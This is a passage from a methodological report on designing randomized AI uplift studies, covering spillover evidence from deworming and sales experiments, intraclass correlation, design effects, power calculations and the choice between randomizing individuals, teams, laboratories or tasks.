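Miguel and Kremer replied with Hicks in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (2015), acknowledging that a coding error had made the benefits seem to reach farther than they did. After correction, the estimated reduction in infections at schools 3 to 6 kilometres away shrank from 10 percentage points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Within treated schools, however, the estimated benefit to untreated pupils rose from 12 percentage points to 18.

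Hicks and colleagues rejected the second reanalysis, arguing that it split a two-year experiment into two weaker ones, gave small schools as much weight as large ones, counted some time before treatment as treated, and ignored spillover. In their view, the attendance effect loses statistical significance only when several of these choices are combined. They were defending their own work, and a later systematic review, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, concludes that the attendance case for deworming is "not proven". For the question of spillover, the attendance dispute matters less than the infection results, where the correction shortened the distance over which spillover appeared but did not remove the effect within schools.

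The same arithmetic applies to an uplift study, and the Kenyan data show that a comparison between people who share an environment can miss most of an effect. But the Kenyan figure of three-quarters can't be used to estimate s, because worms spread without anybody deciding to pass them on, whereas AI help usually requires someone to talk, copy or look. The distances don't carry over either, because a file can travel 600 kilometres as easily as 6. Researchers who want to separate the arms have to know how far the help travels, and a coding error led even a careful study of 75 schools to get the distance wrong at first.

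### Evidence from sales workers

AI advice is more like know-how than like an infection. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to callers. They assigned 653 agents in two offices to four conditions, keeping agents with the same manager together, and gave each agent a randomly chosen partner from the same condition. In the first condition, partners filled in worksheets about their recent calls, asked each other for advice, and could meet again over a free lunch. In the second, partners earned rewards for raising their joint sales. The third combined the meetings and the rewards, and the fourth had neither rewards nor instructions.

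During the four weeks of the experiment, the meetings raised revenue per call by 24% and the rewards alone raised it by 13%. For comparison, a seller at the 75th percentile had been bringing in about 48% more per call than one at the 25th. After the four weeks, the effect of the rewards disappeared, but agents who had held meetings, with or without rewards, were still selling 18–21% more than the control groups twenty weeks later. These figures come from a working paper; the journal version, *Workplace Knowledge Flows* by Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, reports a more cautious headline gain of more than 15%, lasting at least 20 weeks.

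The lasting gains suggest that the agents learned something and were not just trying harder for a month. Weak sellers with strong partners improved the most, and most worksheets contained specific sales advice, such as how to pitch a product bundle.

This is good evidence that a few conversations can pass on valuable skills, but the agents who had partners and no instructions are just as relevant to uplift studies. They worked in the same two offices as the people who held meetings. The researchers also tracked 83 agents in a third office over 600 miles away, who knew nothing about the experiment. The meetings produced the same 24% gain relative to either group, so the new techniques apparently did not spread much to colleagues in the same building. Sandvik and colleagues think the main obstacle was that agents found it socially uncomfortable to ask for help. One agent said an "intimidation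 factor" had kept her from approaching her coworkers.

In an uplift study that recruits strangers and gives them separate tasks, AI help may spread less through conversation than the designers fear. Teammates working on a joint product, however, have good reason to ask each other questions. A talkative comparison participant with a friend in an AI team would also feel little awkwardness about asking for help. Sales technique takes some explaining, and part of each sales agent's pay depended on doing better than colleagues, whereas a participant can forward an AI-written plan in seconds, often without losing anything by it.

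### Evidence from AI users

Teammates shared GPT-4 accounts in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which suggests that AI help spreads readily inside a team. The sharing doesn't show how much one user's advice would help people who never see that user's screen. Those teammates were also allowed to share, whereas comparison participants in another team would normally have neither permission nor the same motive to do so.

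Workplace records are another source of evidence. One analysis uses them to measure spillover among programmers whose peers gained access to the coding assistant Copilot. Even a good estimate from programmers would need adjusting for a laboratory study, where part of the help is physical skill that participants can't paste into a message.

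## How many teams are needed: intraclass correlation, the design effect and power

Assigning whole teams to one arm stops AI help from reaching a comparison participant through a teammate, but the study then provides less information than it would with the same number of independent participants. Teammates' scores tend to be similar, so a fourth member adds less information than the first. The loss depends on team size and on the intraclass correlation, which measures this similarity.

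### How alike teammates are

Participants' scores vary partly because some teams do better than others and partly because members of the same team differ. Statisticians measure both kinds of variation as a variance, the average squared distance from a mean. If B is the variance between teams and W is the variance within them, the intraclass correlation is the between-team share of the total:

ρ = B / (B + W)

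Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so their total variance is 400. If 120 of that lies between teams and 280 within them, the intraclass correlation ρ is 120/400, or 0.3. At a ρ of 0, one member's score doesn't help predict a teammate's, while at a ρ of 1 all members of a team have the same score, as happens when researchers copy one team score to every member.

Teammates may be alike before they start. GFMER's *Cluster Randomized Trials*, a set of slides from a medical training foundation in Geneva, lists people choosing their own group as the first cause of such similarity. For example, strong students team up with strong students. Researchers can remove most of this similarity by forming teams at random, as *Too Late to Prune* did with its student volunteers, though strangers may not work together the way an existing group would.

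Shared conditions make teammates more alike during the session. One team gets the quiet room or the good instrument, and another gets the staff member who explains things badly. Teammates also influence each other, for example by adopting the same plan. A test taken beforehand can't measure either effect, so randomly formed teams could show a ρ near 0 on that test and 0.5 on the final task.

AI access may change ρ. If members of AI teams all follow one AI-written plan, their scores will be more alike than those of teammates in the comparison arm. Sample-size formulas often assume the same ρ in both arms, but planners can use the average of the two values if the arms are equal in size and total variance. If ρ is 0.2 without AI and 0.5 with it, they would use 0.35.

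### From a team's average to the design effect

A participant's score is the overall mean, plus the amount by which the team is better or worse than other teams, plus the amount by which the participant differs from the team. Averaging over the m members of a team shrinks the individual differences, because high and low scorers partly cancel out. It does nothing to the team's own difference, which every member shares. Therefore:

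variance of a team's average = B + W/m

If V is the total variance, B is ρV and W is (1 − ρ)V. Substituting these gives:

ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m = (V/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The average of m unrelated people would have a variance of V/m. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance:

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the example, the average of a team of four has a variance of 120 + 280/4 = 190. The average of four unrelated people would have a variance of 400/4 = 100, so the design effect is 1.9. The standard method is to calculate the sample size needed for unrelated people and multiply it by the design effect. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, credit this method to Donner, Birkett and Buck.

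When groups are large, even a small ρ can raise the design effect more than a large ρ would in small groups. For example, in a class of 25 with a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 2.2.

Teams also vary in size, if only because people drop out. Eldridge, Ashby and Kerry published a formula for this case in 2006:

DE = 1 + ((cv² + 1)m̄ − 1)ρ

Here m̄ is the mean team size and cv, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of team size divided by that mean. Suppose a trial has eight teams of two, eight of four and eight of six. The mean is still four, the standard deviation is 1.63, and cv is 0.41. With ρ at 0.3, DE rises from 1.9 to 2.1.

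That penalty is fairly small, and the formula overstates it for most analyses that use members' individual scores. Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal sizes when cv exceeds 0.23. For a related design in which only one arm's participants work in groups, *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* cites a finding that plausible variation in group size rarely reduces efficiency by more than 10%.

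### What 24 teams can detect

A trial with 96 people in 24 teams of four, 12 teams per arm, and a ρ of 0.3 has a design effect of 1.9. Its effective sample size is 96/1.9, or about 51, so it is about as informative as a trial with 51 unrelated people.

Each team average has a variance of 190, so the difference between the averages of two arms with 12 teams each has a variance of 190/12 + 190/12, or 31.7. The standard error is the square root of this, 5.63 points, and it measures the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. Researchers can use it to calculate the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

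An estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05) if it is at least 2.07 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect must be about 0.86 standard errors beyond that threshold. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is therefore (2.07 + 0.86) × 5.63, or about 16.5 points, which is 0.83 standard deviations.

The two multipliers come from the t-distribution with 22 degrees of freedom, which is 24 teams minus one for each arm's average. They are larger than the normal distribution's multipliers because 24 teams give only a rough estimate of how much teams vary. With 96 unrelated people, there would be 94 degrees of freedom, the standard error would be 4.08 points, and the MDE would be about 11.6 points, or 0.58 standard deviations.

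An effect of 0.83 standard deviations is large. If AI really added 8 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, this trial would have only a 27% chance of detecting it.

If each team hands in one joint product, the trial has 24 scores and no design effect to calculate. Its MDE is about 1.20 standard deviations of team scores, which can equal the same number of points as 0.83 standard deviations of individual scores, because team scores usually vary less. If joint products varied as much as the average of four members' scores, their standard deviation would be √190, or 13.8 points, and the MDE would again be about 16.5 points. Readers who compare effect sizes across studies should check whether each study used the standard deviation of individual or team scores.

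### Larger teams reach a ceiling

An arm with k teams of m people gives the same statistical precision as km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent participants, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. As m grows, this number approaches k/ρ but never exceeds it. With 12 teams per arm and a ρ of 0.3, each arm is therefore equivalent to at most 12/0.3 = 40 independent participants, however large the teams are.

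| Members per team | People in the trial | Unrelated people each arm is worth | MDE in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 18 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 96 | 25 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 192 | 31 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 480 | 36 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 39 | 0.66 |

Going from 96 people to 2,400 lowers the MDE by only a fifth, assuming that ρ stays at 0.3 as teams grow.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, base a quick feasibility check on the ceiling. Researchers multiply the number of unrelated people each arm would need by ρ. If the result is larger than the number of clusters available per arm, no cluster size will be enough. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes 99 unrelated people per arm. If ρ is 0.3, the result is 29.7, so a trial needs at least 30 teams per arm, however large the teams are.

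Their example is a trial of support workers for new mothers, intended to raise breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. The region had 40 midwifery teams, or 20 per arm, and ρ in similar trials had ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. An individually randomized trial would need 385 women per arm. At the low end of that range, 385 × 0.005 is about 2, well below the 20 teams per arm, and 22 women from each team would be enough. At the high end, 385 × 0.07 is about 27, which is more than 20, so the trial could not detect the 10-point rise with 80% power no matter how many women it recruited. The smallest rise it could detect with that power was about 12 points, which would take 189 women from each team.

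Trials with very few clusters reach the ceiling even sooner. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that five clusters per arm can't provide 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation if ρ is above 0.079. That calculation uses the normal distribution, which overstates power when there are only ten clusters. With the t-distribution, the limit is about 0.06.

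### Detecting a moderate effect at two thresholds

Where a field has no established effect sizes, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, written d = 0.3 to 0.4. The number of teams per arm is then approximately:

k = 2 × C × DE / (m × d²)

C depends on the chosen power and significance threshold, and is 7.85 for 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05. With teams of four, ρ = 0.3 and d = 0.4, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 1.9 / (4 × 0.16) = 46.6, so the trial needs about 47 teams per arm, or 376 people in total.

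The guidelines also propose a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. C then rises to 13.31, and the trial needs about 80 teams per arm, or 640 people in total. Using the t-distribution adds about one team per arm at either threshold. For d = 0.3, the two thresholds require about 83 and 141 teams per arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had enough participants for only 27 teams of four.

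The guidelines justify the stricter threshold on the grounds that early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse their data in many ways, which makes false positives a particular danger. In studies of misuse, missed effects are also a danger because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous system, whereas a false positive may lead it to add unnecessary safeguards. If AI truly improved scores by 0.8 standard deviations, the 24-team trial would detect this 78% of the time at the 0.05 threshold but only 41% at 0.005. Adopting the stricter threshold without adding teams therefore makes false reassurance more likely, at least among readers who take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

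The guidelines do tell researchers to treat p-values as a continuum and to report effect sizes with confidence intervals, which reduces this danger. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research. In one of their examples, a study with 30 participants per condition is said to have less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. That is true at a significance threshold of 0.005, where the power is about 10%, but not at 0.05, where it is about 33%.

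A developer who wants to show that an AI system adds little needs a different calculation. If the system adds nothing, an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 0.4 or more with a one-sided 5% test requires about 37 teams of four per arm. This is fewer than 47, but about three times as many per arm as in the 24-team trial.

Finding out who benefits most requires even more teams. The guidelines estimate that testing an interaction, such as whether AI helps novices more than experts, takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, so 47 teams per arm would become almost 190.

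### A trial with 150 student teams

*Too Late to Prune* reports a fairly large team experiment. The researchers recruited 450 students at a Chinese university and randomly assigned them to 150 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into new products. They spent 15 minutes finding ideas, 15 choosing and developing them, and 10 on a final check.

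The researchers planned 30 teams for each of five conditions: no AI, AI while finding ideas, AI while choosing among them, AI throughout, and AI while finding ideas with a warning against relying on it. With 30 teams per condition, a comparison of any two conditions had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.74 standard deviations of team scores, so even 450 people were enough to detect only fairly large effects.

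Technical failures removed two teams. Among the remaining 148, expert judges gave an average creativity rating of 4.88 to teams that had AI while finding ideas and 4.52 to teams that had it while choosing among them. The difference of 0.36 points equals 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018). Teams without AI averaged 4.39.

The observed effect of 0.62 is statistically significant even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 0.74 used in planning. The MDE is the true effect that a trial would detect 80% of the time, and with 30 teams per arm, any estimate above about 0.52 is significant. Significant results from trials with few teams tend to exaggerate the true effect. If the true effect were 0.4, for example, a trial of this size would produce a significant result about a third of the time, and the estimate would then be at least 0.52.

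Teams that had AI only while choosing scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than teams without it (p = 0.43), with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. Late access could have done nothing, or it could have helped about as much as many planners hope AI will. The comparison of early with late access is fairly strong evidence that early access was better in this task, but the comparison with no AI is too imprecise to show that late access was useless.

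### Choosing a value for ρ

No AI uplift study seems to have published the ρ of its members' scores. In three of the main team experiments (the Procter & Gamble experiment, the experiment by Li and colleagues, and *Too Late to Prune*), ρ can't be calculated from the main outcome because teams handed in joint work and members had no separate scores.

*Too Late to Prune* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.44, but this measures how well the four judges agreed, so it is the wrong quantity for the design effect. The design effect needs the correlation among people on the same team, which has the same name because the mathematics is similar, with people grouped by team instead of ratings grouped by proposal.

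Most published values of ρ come from health research and are low. In *Is a pilot study useful*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues put ρ below 0.05 for most patient outcomes in primary care. *Evaluation of two prevention programs 'Early Steps' and 'Faustlos' in daycare centers* uses 0.0465 for change in children's scores within daycare centres, a value taken from an earlier study in Frankfurt. The range for midwifery teams, 0.005 to 0.07, describes the mothers in their care, who mostly never meet, not the midwives. Values for people who share a laboratory bench are harder to find.

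Four people who spend a day solving one problem together will probably be more alike than patients of the same doctor. The 0.3 in the 24-team trial is therefore a planning assumption, and a careful plan would test a range of values:

| ρ | Design effect, teams of four | 96 people are worth | MDE with 24 teams | Teams per arm for d = 0.4, threshold 0.05 | The same, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
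| 0.05 | 1.15 | 83 | 0.64 | 29 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 74 | 0.68 | 32 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 60 | 0.76 | 40 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 51 | 0.83 | 47 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 38 | 0.95 | 62 | 105 |

The required number of teams roughly doubles across this range. A study that assumed the health-research value of 0.05 and recruited 29 teams per arm would have far too few if ρ turned out to be 0.3. A researcher limited to 24 teams doesn't need to know ρ exactly, because 24 is too few to detect a moderate effect even at the most favourable value in the table.

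Uplift studies could narrow the range by scoring team members individually as well as jointly and publishing the resulting ρ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that clustered studies do so.

### Why a small pilot estimates ρ badly

A small pilot is unlikely to give a good estimate of the intraclass correlation, ρ, although *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists estimating it among the purposes of a pilot. The between-team variance is a variance of *team* averages, so estimating it well takes many teams, and adding people to each team does not increase the number of averages.

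*Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* (Simpson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 170 pilot or feasibility trials and found a median of four clusters per arm. The median was about four whether or not the researchers meant to estimate the intraclass correlation, ρ.

Suppose a pilot with eight teams of four gives an estimate of 0.3 for the intraclass correlation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.76. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.4 would need 25 teams per arm if the true correlation were 0, and 81 if it were 0.76. If the true correlation were 0.3, about one in ten such pilots would find no correlation between teammates. Even the full 24-team trial would leave an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.54.

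Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2015) concluded from simulations in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* that pilots will usually be too small to estimate ρ precisely enough. Kerry and colleagues add that relying on a pilot will often make the main trial too small. An estimate that is too low by chance is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it seems to justify a cheaper study.

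Using a pilot's ρ is easier to justify if planners allow for its imprecision. Simpson and colleagues report that when Lewis and Julious did this for clusters of 15 to 20 people, the required size of the main trial levelled off once the pilot had four to eight clusters per arm. That is still more clusters than many uplift researchers would include in a pilot, and a team of four carries less information than a cluster of 15 to 20. Simpson and colleagues repeat the usual advice not to rely on a single pilot for ρ.

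Researchers can also re-estimate ρ partway through the main trial and adjust its size. Rutterford and colleagues think this may suit trials that recruit many clusters over a long period, but they note that nobody knows how early an interim estimate becomes stable. In a trial with a planned total of 24 teams, the interim estimate would be based on very little data. A pilot with eight teams can still show quite well whether the task is too hard or the AI system's logs are incomplete.

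### What buys power

Researchers can improve on the 24-team trial in several ways. In the table below, ρ stays at 0.3 and the threshold at 0.05.

| Change | People | MDE in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None: 24 teams of four | 96 | 0.83 |
| Twice as many teams | 192 | 0.57 |
| Teams twice as large | 192 | 0.75 |
| The same people in 48 pairs | 96 | 0.67 |
| A baseline score that correlates 0.6 with the final score, both averaged by team | 96 | 0.66 |

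Doubling the number of teams increases power much more than doubling their size, although both require 192 people. Splitting the same people into pairs can also increase power, but the experiment would then measure AI's effect on pairs, which may differ from its effect on groups of four.

When researchers can choose the cluster size, as when they sample students from classes, they can base the choice on cost. Rutterford and colleagues give the most efficient cluster size as the square root of [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × (cost per cluster / cost per person). If ρ is 0.3, the best size is about three when adding a team costs four times as much as adding a person, and about five when it costs ten times as much. Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues (2017), in *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials*, recommend adding members only until extra ones contribute almost nothing.

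A baseline test, given before randomization, shows which teams were already strong, and the analysis can remove that part of the variation. If r is the correlation between teams' average baseline and final scores, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r². An r of 0.6 multiplies the variance by 0.64, which reduces it as much as recruiting 56% more teams would, while an r of 0.3 is equivalent to recruiting only about 10% more.

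The test should therefore resemble the main task. A test of general ability may not be enough, because members' average intelligence did not significantly predict group performance in the work by Woolley and colleagues. At a correlation of 0.2, the adjustment increases power only about as much as adding 4% more teams. The test must also differ enough from the main task that it doesn't teach participants the answer.

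Subtracting the baseline from the final score is a worse way to use the baseline. It multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r), which is 0.8 when r is 0.6. When r is below 0.5, the factor is above 1, so it would be better to ignore the baseline.

Better scoring can reduce the number of teams needed, because noise in the scores adds to the variation between teams. Suppose four judges rate each team's product, and their average has a reliability of 0.44, meaning that 44% of its variance reflects real differences between products. Adding four equally reliable judges would raise the reliability to about 0.61 and cut the total variance by 28%. That is equivalent to recruiting 39% more teams, and eight hours of a judge's time may well cost less than another team. The gain would be smaller if the judges disagreed mainly because some were stricter than others, since those differences already cancel out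 in the comparison between arms when every judge scores every team.

A graded outcome carries much more information than a pass-or-fail one, especially when success is rare. In the earlier example of a job with four stages, giving AI to all four members raised a team's chance of finishing from 6.3% to 13.0%. With 12 teams per arm, researchers would expect about 0.8 successes without AI and 1.6 with it. To detect this doubling with 80% power, they would need about 300 teams per arm, or 2,400 people across both arms. In the task where any one member's success was enough, AI access raised the team's chance from 18.5% to 26.8%, and researchers would need about 400 teams per arm to detect the increase with the same power.

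Counting completed stages considerably reduces the first of these numbers. If every team attempts all four stages, AI raises the average number completed from 2.0 to 2.4, and about 97 teams per arm would be enough. Researchers would have to give teams that failed a stage a clean starting point for the next one so that they could continue. The count would then measure progress on separate stages, not a team's chance of completing the whole job.

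## Choosing what to randomize: people, teams, laboratories or tasks

The 24-team trial randomizes whole teams, so its 96 people provide only about as much statistical information as 51 unrelated people would. Researchers could randomize individuals instead, but AI users and comparison participants would then work together in the same teams. Randomizing whole laboratories would separate the two groups more but leave even fewer units.

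*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the structure of the interference, which means randomizing groups that have little influence on one another. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise randomizing at the lowest level that the risk of contamination allows, because smaller units are more numerous. Where people share freely, using units large enough to contain the sharing may leave too few to randomize.

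### The units and the questions they can answer

If participants work alone and have no contact with each other, the individual is the natural unit to randomize. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) suggests randomizing individuals when researchers can limit the AI system to particular people, and randomizing groups when they can't.

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, came close to the ideal conditions for individual assignment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomized 5,940 customer service agents by their ID numbers. For four weeks, 2,895 agents had an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions during customer chats, and 3,045 did not. The agents worked independently, and 84% of the company's official agents worked entirely from home. Access cut the time to identify a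 customer's problem by 8.2% and the length of a chat by 1.1%, effects so small that only a trial with thousands of independent units could detect them.

Even there, the two arms drew customers from the same pool, so faster AI users could in principle have changed the comparison agents' workload. But AI users made up only about 8% of the company's official agents, and a 1.1% time saving on their chats could hardly have affected other agents.

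Software developers are a harder case because those on the same team edit and review each other's code. If individuals are randomized, developers in the comparison group can build on code that an AI assistant helped write. Randomizing whole teams leaves far fewer units. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) pooled three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company gave a coding assistant to a random subset of developers. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

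Randomizing members within a team measures the gap between AI users and the teammates who work beside them. To measure what AI does for a team as a whole, an experiment needs some teams without AI, which randomizing whole teams provides. Hemming and Taljaard accept interest in the total effect, direct and indirect, as a good reason to randomize clusters. Randomizing whole teams also means that nobody has to watch a teammate use a system they were denied, which should reduce the demoralization that can inflate an estimate.

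Researchers who randomize teams of different sizes have to say whether they are estimating the effect for the average team or the average person. Suppose half the teams have two members and gain 4 points from AI, and the other half have six members and gain 12. The average team gains 8 points, but the average person belongs to a team that gains 10.

Whole laboratories or training cohorts are the safer unit if teams share a room, an instrument or a supervisor, but randomizing them sharply reduces the number of units. If the 24 teams come from six laboratories, the study has only three units per arm. There are 20 ways to choose three laboratories out of six, so a test based on the random assignment can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the effect. Hemming and Taljaard put the theoretical minimum at eight clusters, four per arm, and recommend many more.

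Researchers with only one laboratory can randomize sessions. The surgical trial protocol *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme* does this by drawing lots for each hospital on each day, so that every patient a team treats that day gets the same care. An uplift study could likewise bring in new teams each day and draw lots to decide whether everyone present has AI. AI users and comparison participants would never meet at work, but staff could still pass on tips from one day to the next, and files or instrument settings could stay behind. Patients treated at the same hospital on the same day share an assignment, so the number of days limits the study's precision just as the number of teams does when teams are randomized, even though the protocol describes allocation as completely random at the level of the patient.

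The smallest unit to randomize is the task. In a crossover design, the same person or team does one task with AI and a comparable one without it, in random order. If each of the 24 teams does this and its two scores correlate at 0.6, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) falls from 0.83 standard deviations to about 0.37, because each team serves as its own comparison. Hemming and Taljaard call crossover the best way to gain efficiency from a fixed number of clusters, but they rule it out where the first condition could affect results under the second.

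In an uplift study, learning is likely to carry over from one task to the next. A team that has AI first may remember the method or the answers AI gave when it later works without AI. Suppose the true effect is 0.8 and these teams keep half of the benefit. Their measured effect would be 0.4, compared with 0.8 for teams that have AI second, so with equal numbers of each the estimate would average 0.6. The estimate could instead be too high if teams that relied on AI for one task make less effort on the next.

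Giving every team AI only on its second task prevents carry-over from AI use but mixes the effect of AI with the effect of practice. Randomizing the order and analyzing only the first task avoids both problems, but leaves an ordinary 24-team trial. Crossover suits short tasks that have little in common, such as answering unrelated questions, much better than laboratory projects that take weeks and teach people how to do the next one.

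The table below matches each unit to the three estimands introduced earlier.

| What researchers randomize | Lone actor | One AI user | Full access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people working alone | Yes | No | No | Comparison participants may use AI anyway |
| Members within each team | Only if teammates don't affect each other | No | No | Spillover inside the team |
| Whole teams | No | Yes, if each AI team has one user | Yes | Few units |
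| Laboratories or cohorts | Yes, if people work alone | Yes | Yes | Very few units |
| Sessions | Yes, if people work alone | Yes | Yes | Staff, files and equipment carry over |
| Tasks within a person or team | Yes, if people work alone | Yes | Yes | Learning carries over |

### Torgerson's case for randomizing individuals

Torgerson (2001) argued in *Contamination in trials* that randomizing whole teams to prevent sharing, as many trialists would, is often a mistake. Contamination here means that comparison participants take up the treatment, whether directly or through others. It shrinks the measured effect, but a larger sample can make the smaller effect detectable. Cluster randomization also requires a larger sample, and it adds a risk of recruitment bias.

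His main example is a trial of counselling for adults at high risk of heart disease. To detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41% with 90% power, the researchers would have needed 1,282 people if they had randomized individuals. They randomized clusters instead, which required 2,000. Torgerson calculated that a trial that randomized 2,000 people individually could have detected a fall of 7 percentage points instead of 9. It could therefore still have detected the effect of counselling if about 20% of the comparison group had received its full benefit, or about 40% if second-hand counselling worked half as well.

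If a share s of the effect reaches the comparison group (contamination), the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², which is about two when s is 30%. According to Torgerson, cluster trials need fewer people than individually randomized trials only when contamination exceeds 30%.

His own tables show that this threshold depends on how much clustering increases the required sample. For one effect size, an individually randomized trial needs 116 people with no contamination and 236 with 30% contamination. A cluster trial with groups of ten and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.01 needs only 126, the same as an individually randomized trial with 5% contamination. The 30% figure applies when clustering roughly doubles the required sample. For teams of four with a ρ of 0.3, clustering multiplies the required sample by 1.9 (the design effect), so the 30% figure may well be about right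 for uplift studies.

In *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015) similarly expected, before reviewing mental health trials, that cluster randomization would outperform individual randomization only with high contamination, modest ρ and small clusters. In the simulations in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, individual randomization also had more power in most situations. Educational trials are closer to uplift studies, because what people learn, like AI advice, spreads when they tell each other about it.

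### The break-even point for 24 teams

Researchers could apply Torgerson's idea to the 24-team trial by randomly assigning two members of each team to the AI arm and the other two to the comparison arm. Each team's estimate of the effect is then the average outcome of its two AI users minus the average outcome of the other two. This subtraction cancels out whatever makes one team better than another, leaving only the variation within teams.

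With a ρ of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance within teams is 280. Each team's difference has a variance of 280/2 + 280/2, or 280, and the average over 24 teams has a variance of 280/24, or 11.7. The standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 when researchers randomize whole teams. The MDE is about 10 points, or 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.83. It is also lower than the 0.58 for 96 unrelated people, because teammates' scores are correlated and comparing them removes some of the noise that remains when comparing unrelated people.

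Spillover cancels part of this advantage. If a share s of the effect spills over to teammates, the split trial measures (1 − s) times the true effect, so it has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.50/(1 − s). This equals the whole-team figure of 0.83 when s is about 0.39, and splitting teams has more power when s is smaller than that.

The break-even point depends on ρ:

| ρ | MDE with split teams, no spillover | MDE with whole teams | Break-even s |
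|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Splitting looks best when teammates are most alike, but the reason they are alike matters. If strong students chose to work together, a high ρ indicates little about how much they will share. If teammates score similarly because they adopt the same plan, AI help will probably spread through that plan, and s will be high too. A team in the row with a ρ of 0.5 might then have an s of 0.8.

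There is little evidence on how large s might be. Torgerson knew of no published estimates from trials that might have used clusters to avoid contamination. The closest he found was a review of cancer trials in which an average of 18% of patients crossed from one treatment to another. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* later found that in mental health trials about one in eight comparison participants typically received the active treatment. If they got its full benefit, s would be about 0.13, well below the break-even point for a ρ of 0.3. But s could be higher in AI experiments, because an AI-written protocol is much easier to pass on than a course of therapy.

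Torgerson suggested measuring contamination in a pilot that randomizes individuals. A trial of toothbrushing lessons and text messages in schools did something similar. According to *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots*, the researchers could randomize year groups or whole schools. They piloted year groups, the more efficient option, and kept the option of switching to schools if that proved infeasible. An uplift study could likewise pilot team-level assignment within one laboratory, then switch to randomizing whole laboratories if teams kept sharing files.

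### Power is not the same as accuracy

The break-even calculation covers only the chance of detecting *some* effect. Suppose the true effect of AI is 0.8 standard deviations and s is 0.3. The split trial then has about an 88% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, compared with about 78% for the whole-team trial, but its average estimate is 0.56 standard deviations.

A developer might decide to add safeguards if the effect is 0.7 or more. The split trial's estimate will wrongly fall below that line about 79% of the time, and the whole-team trial's about 36% of the time. With four times as many teams, the split trial's error rate rises to 95%, while the whole-team trial's falls to 24%.

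Torgerson conceded that a trial with contamination might find a significant effect that looks too small to matter, but replied that researchers rarely design trials around the smallest clinically important effect. That may have been true of medicine in 2001, but in misuse research a low estimate of uplift may be treated as grounds for releasing a model.

Hemming and Taljaard offer another argument for individual randomization, which is that contamination at least has a predictable effect, pulling the estimate towards zero. That is right when comparison participants inadvertently receive the treatment, but queues for an instrument or for staff can inflate the estimate. Assigning members of the same team to different arms allows both kinds of interference to affect the comparison, and nobody can be sure which is larger.

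They also note that researchers who measure contamination accurately can estimate the effect on people who comply with their assignment. This helps when a comparison participant opens a chatbot, which computer logs may record, but not when one reads a teammate's notes, because the method assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect another's score.

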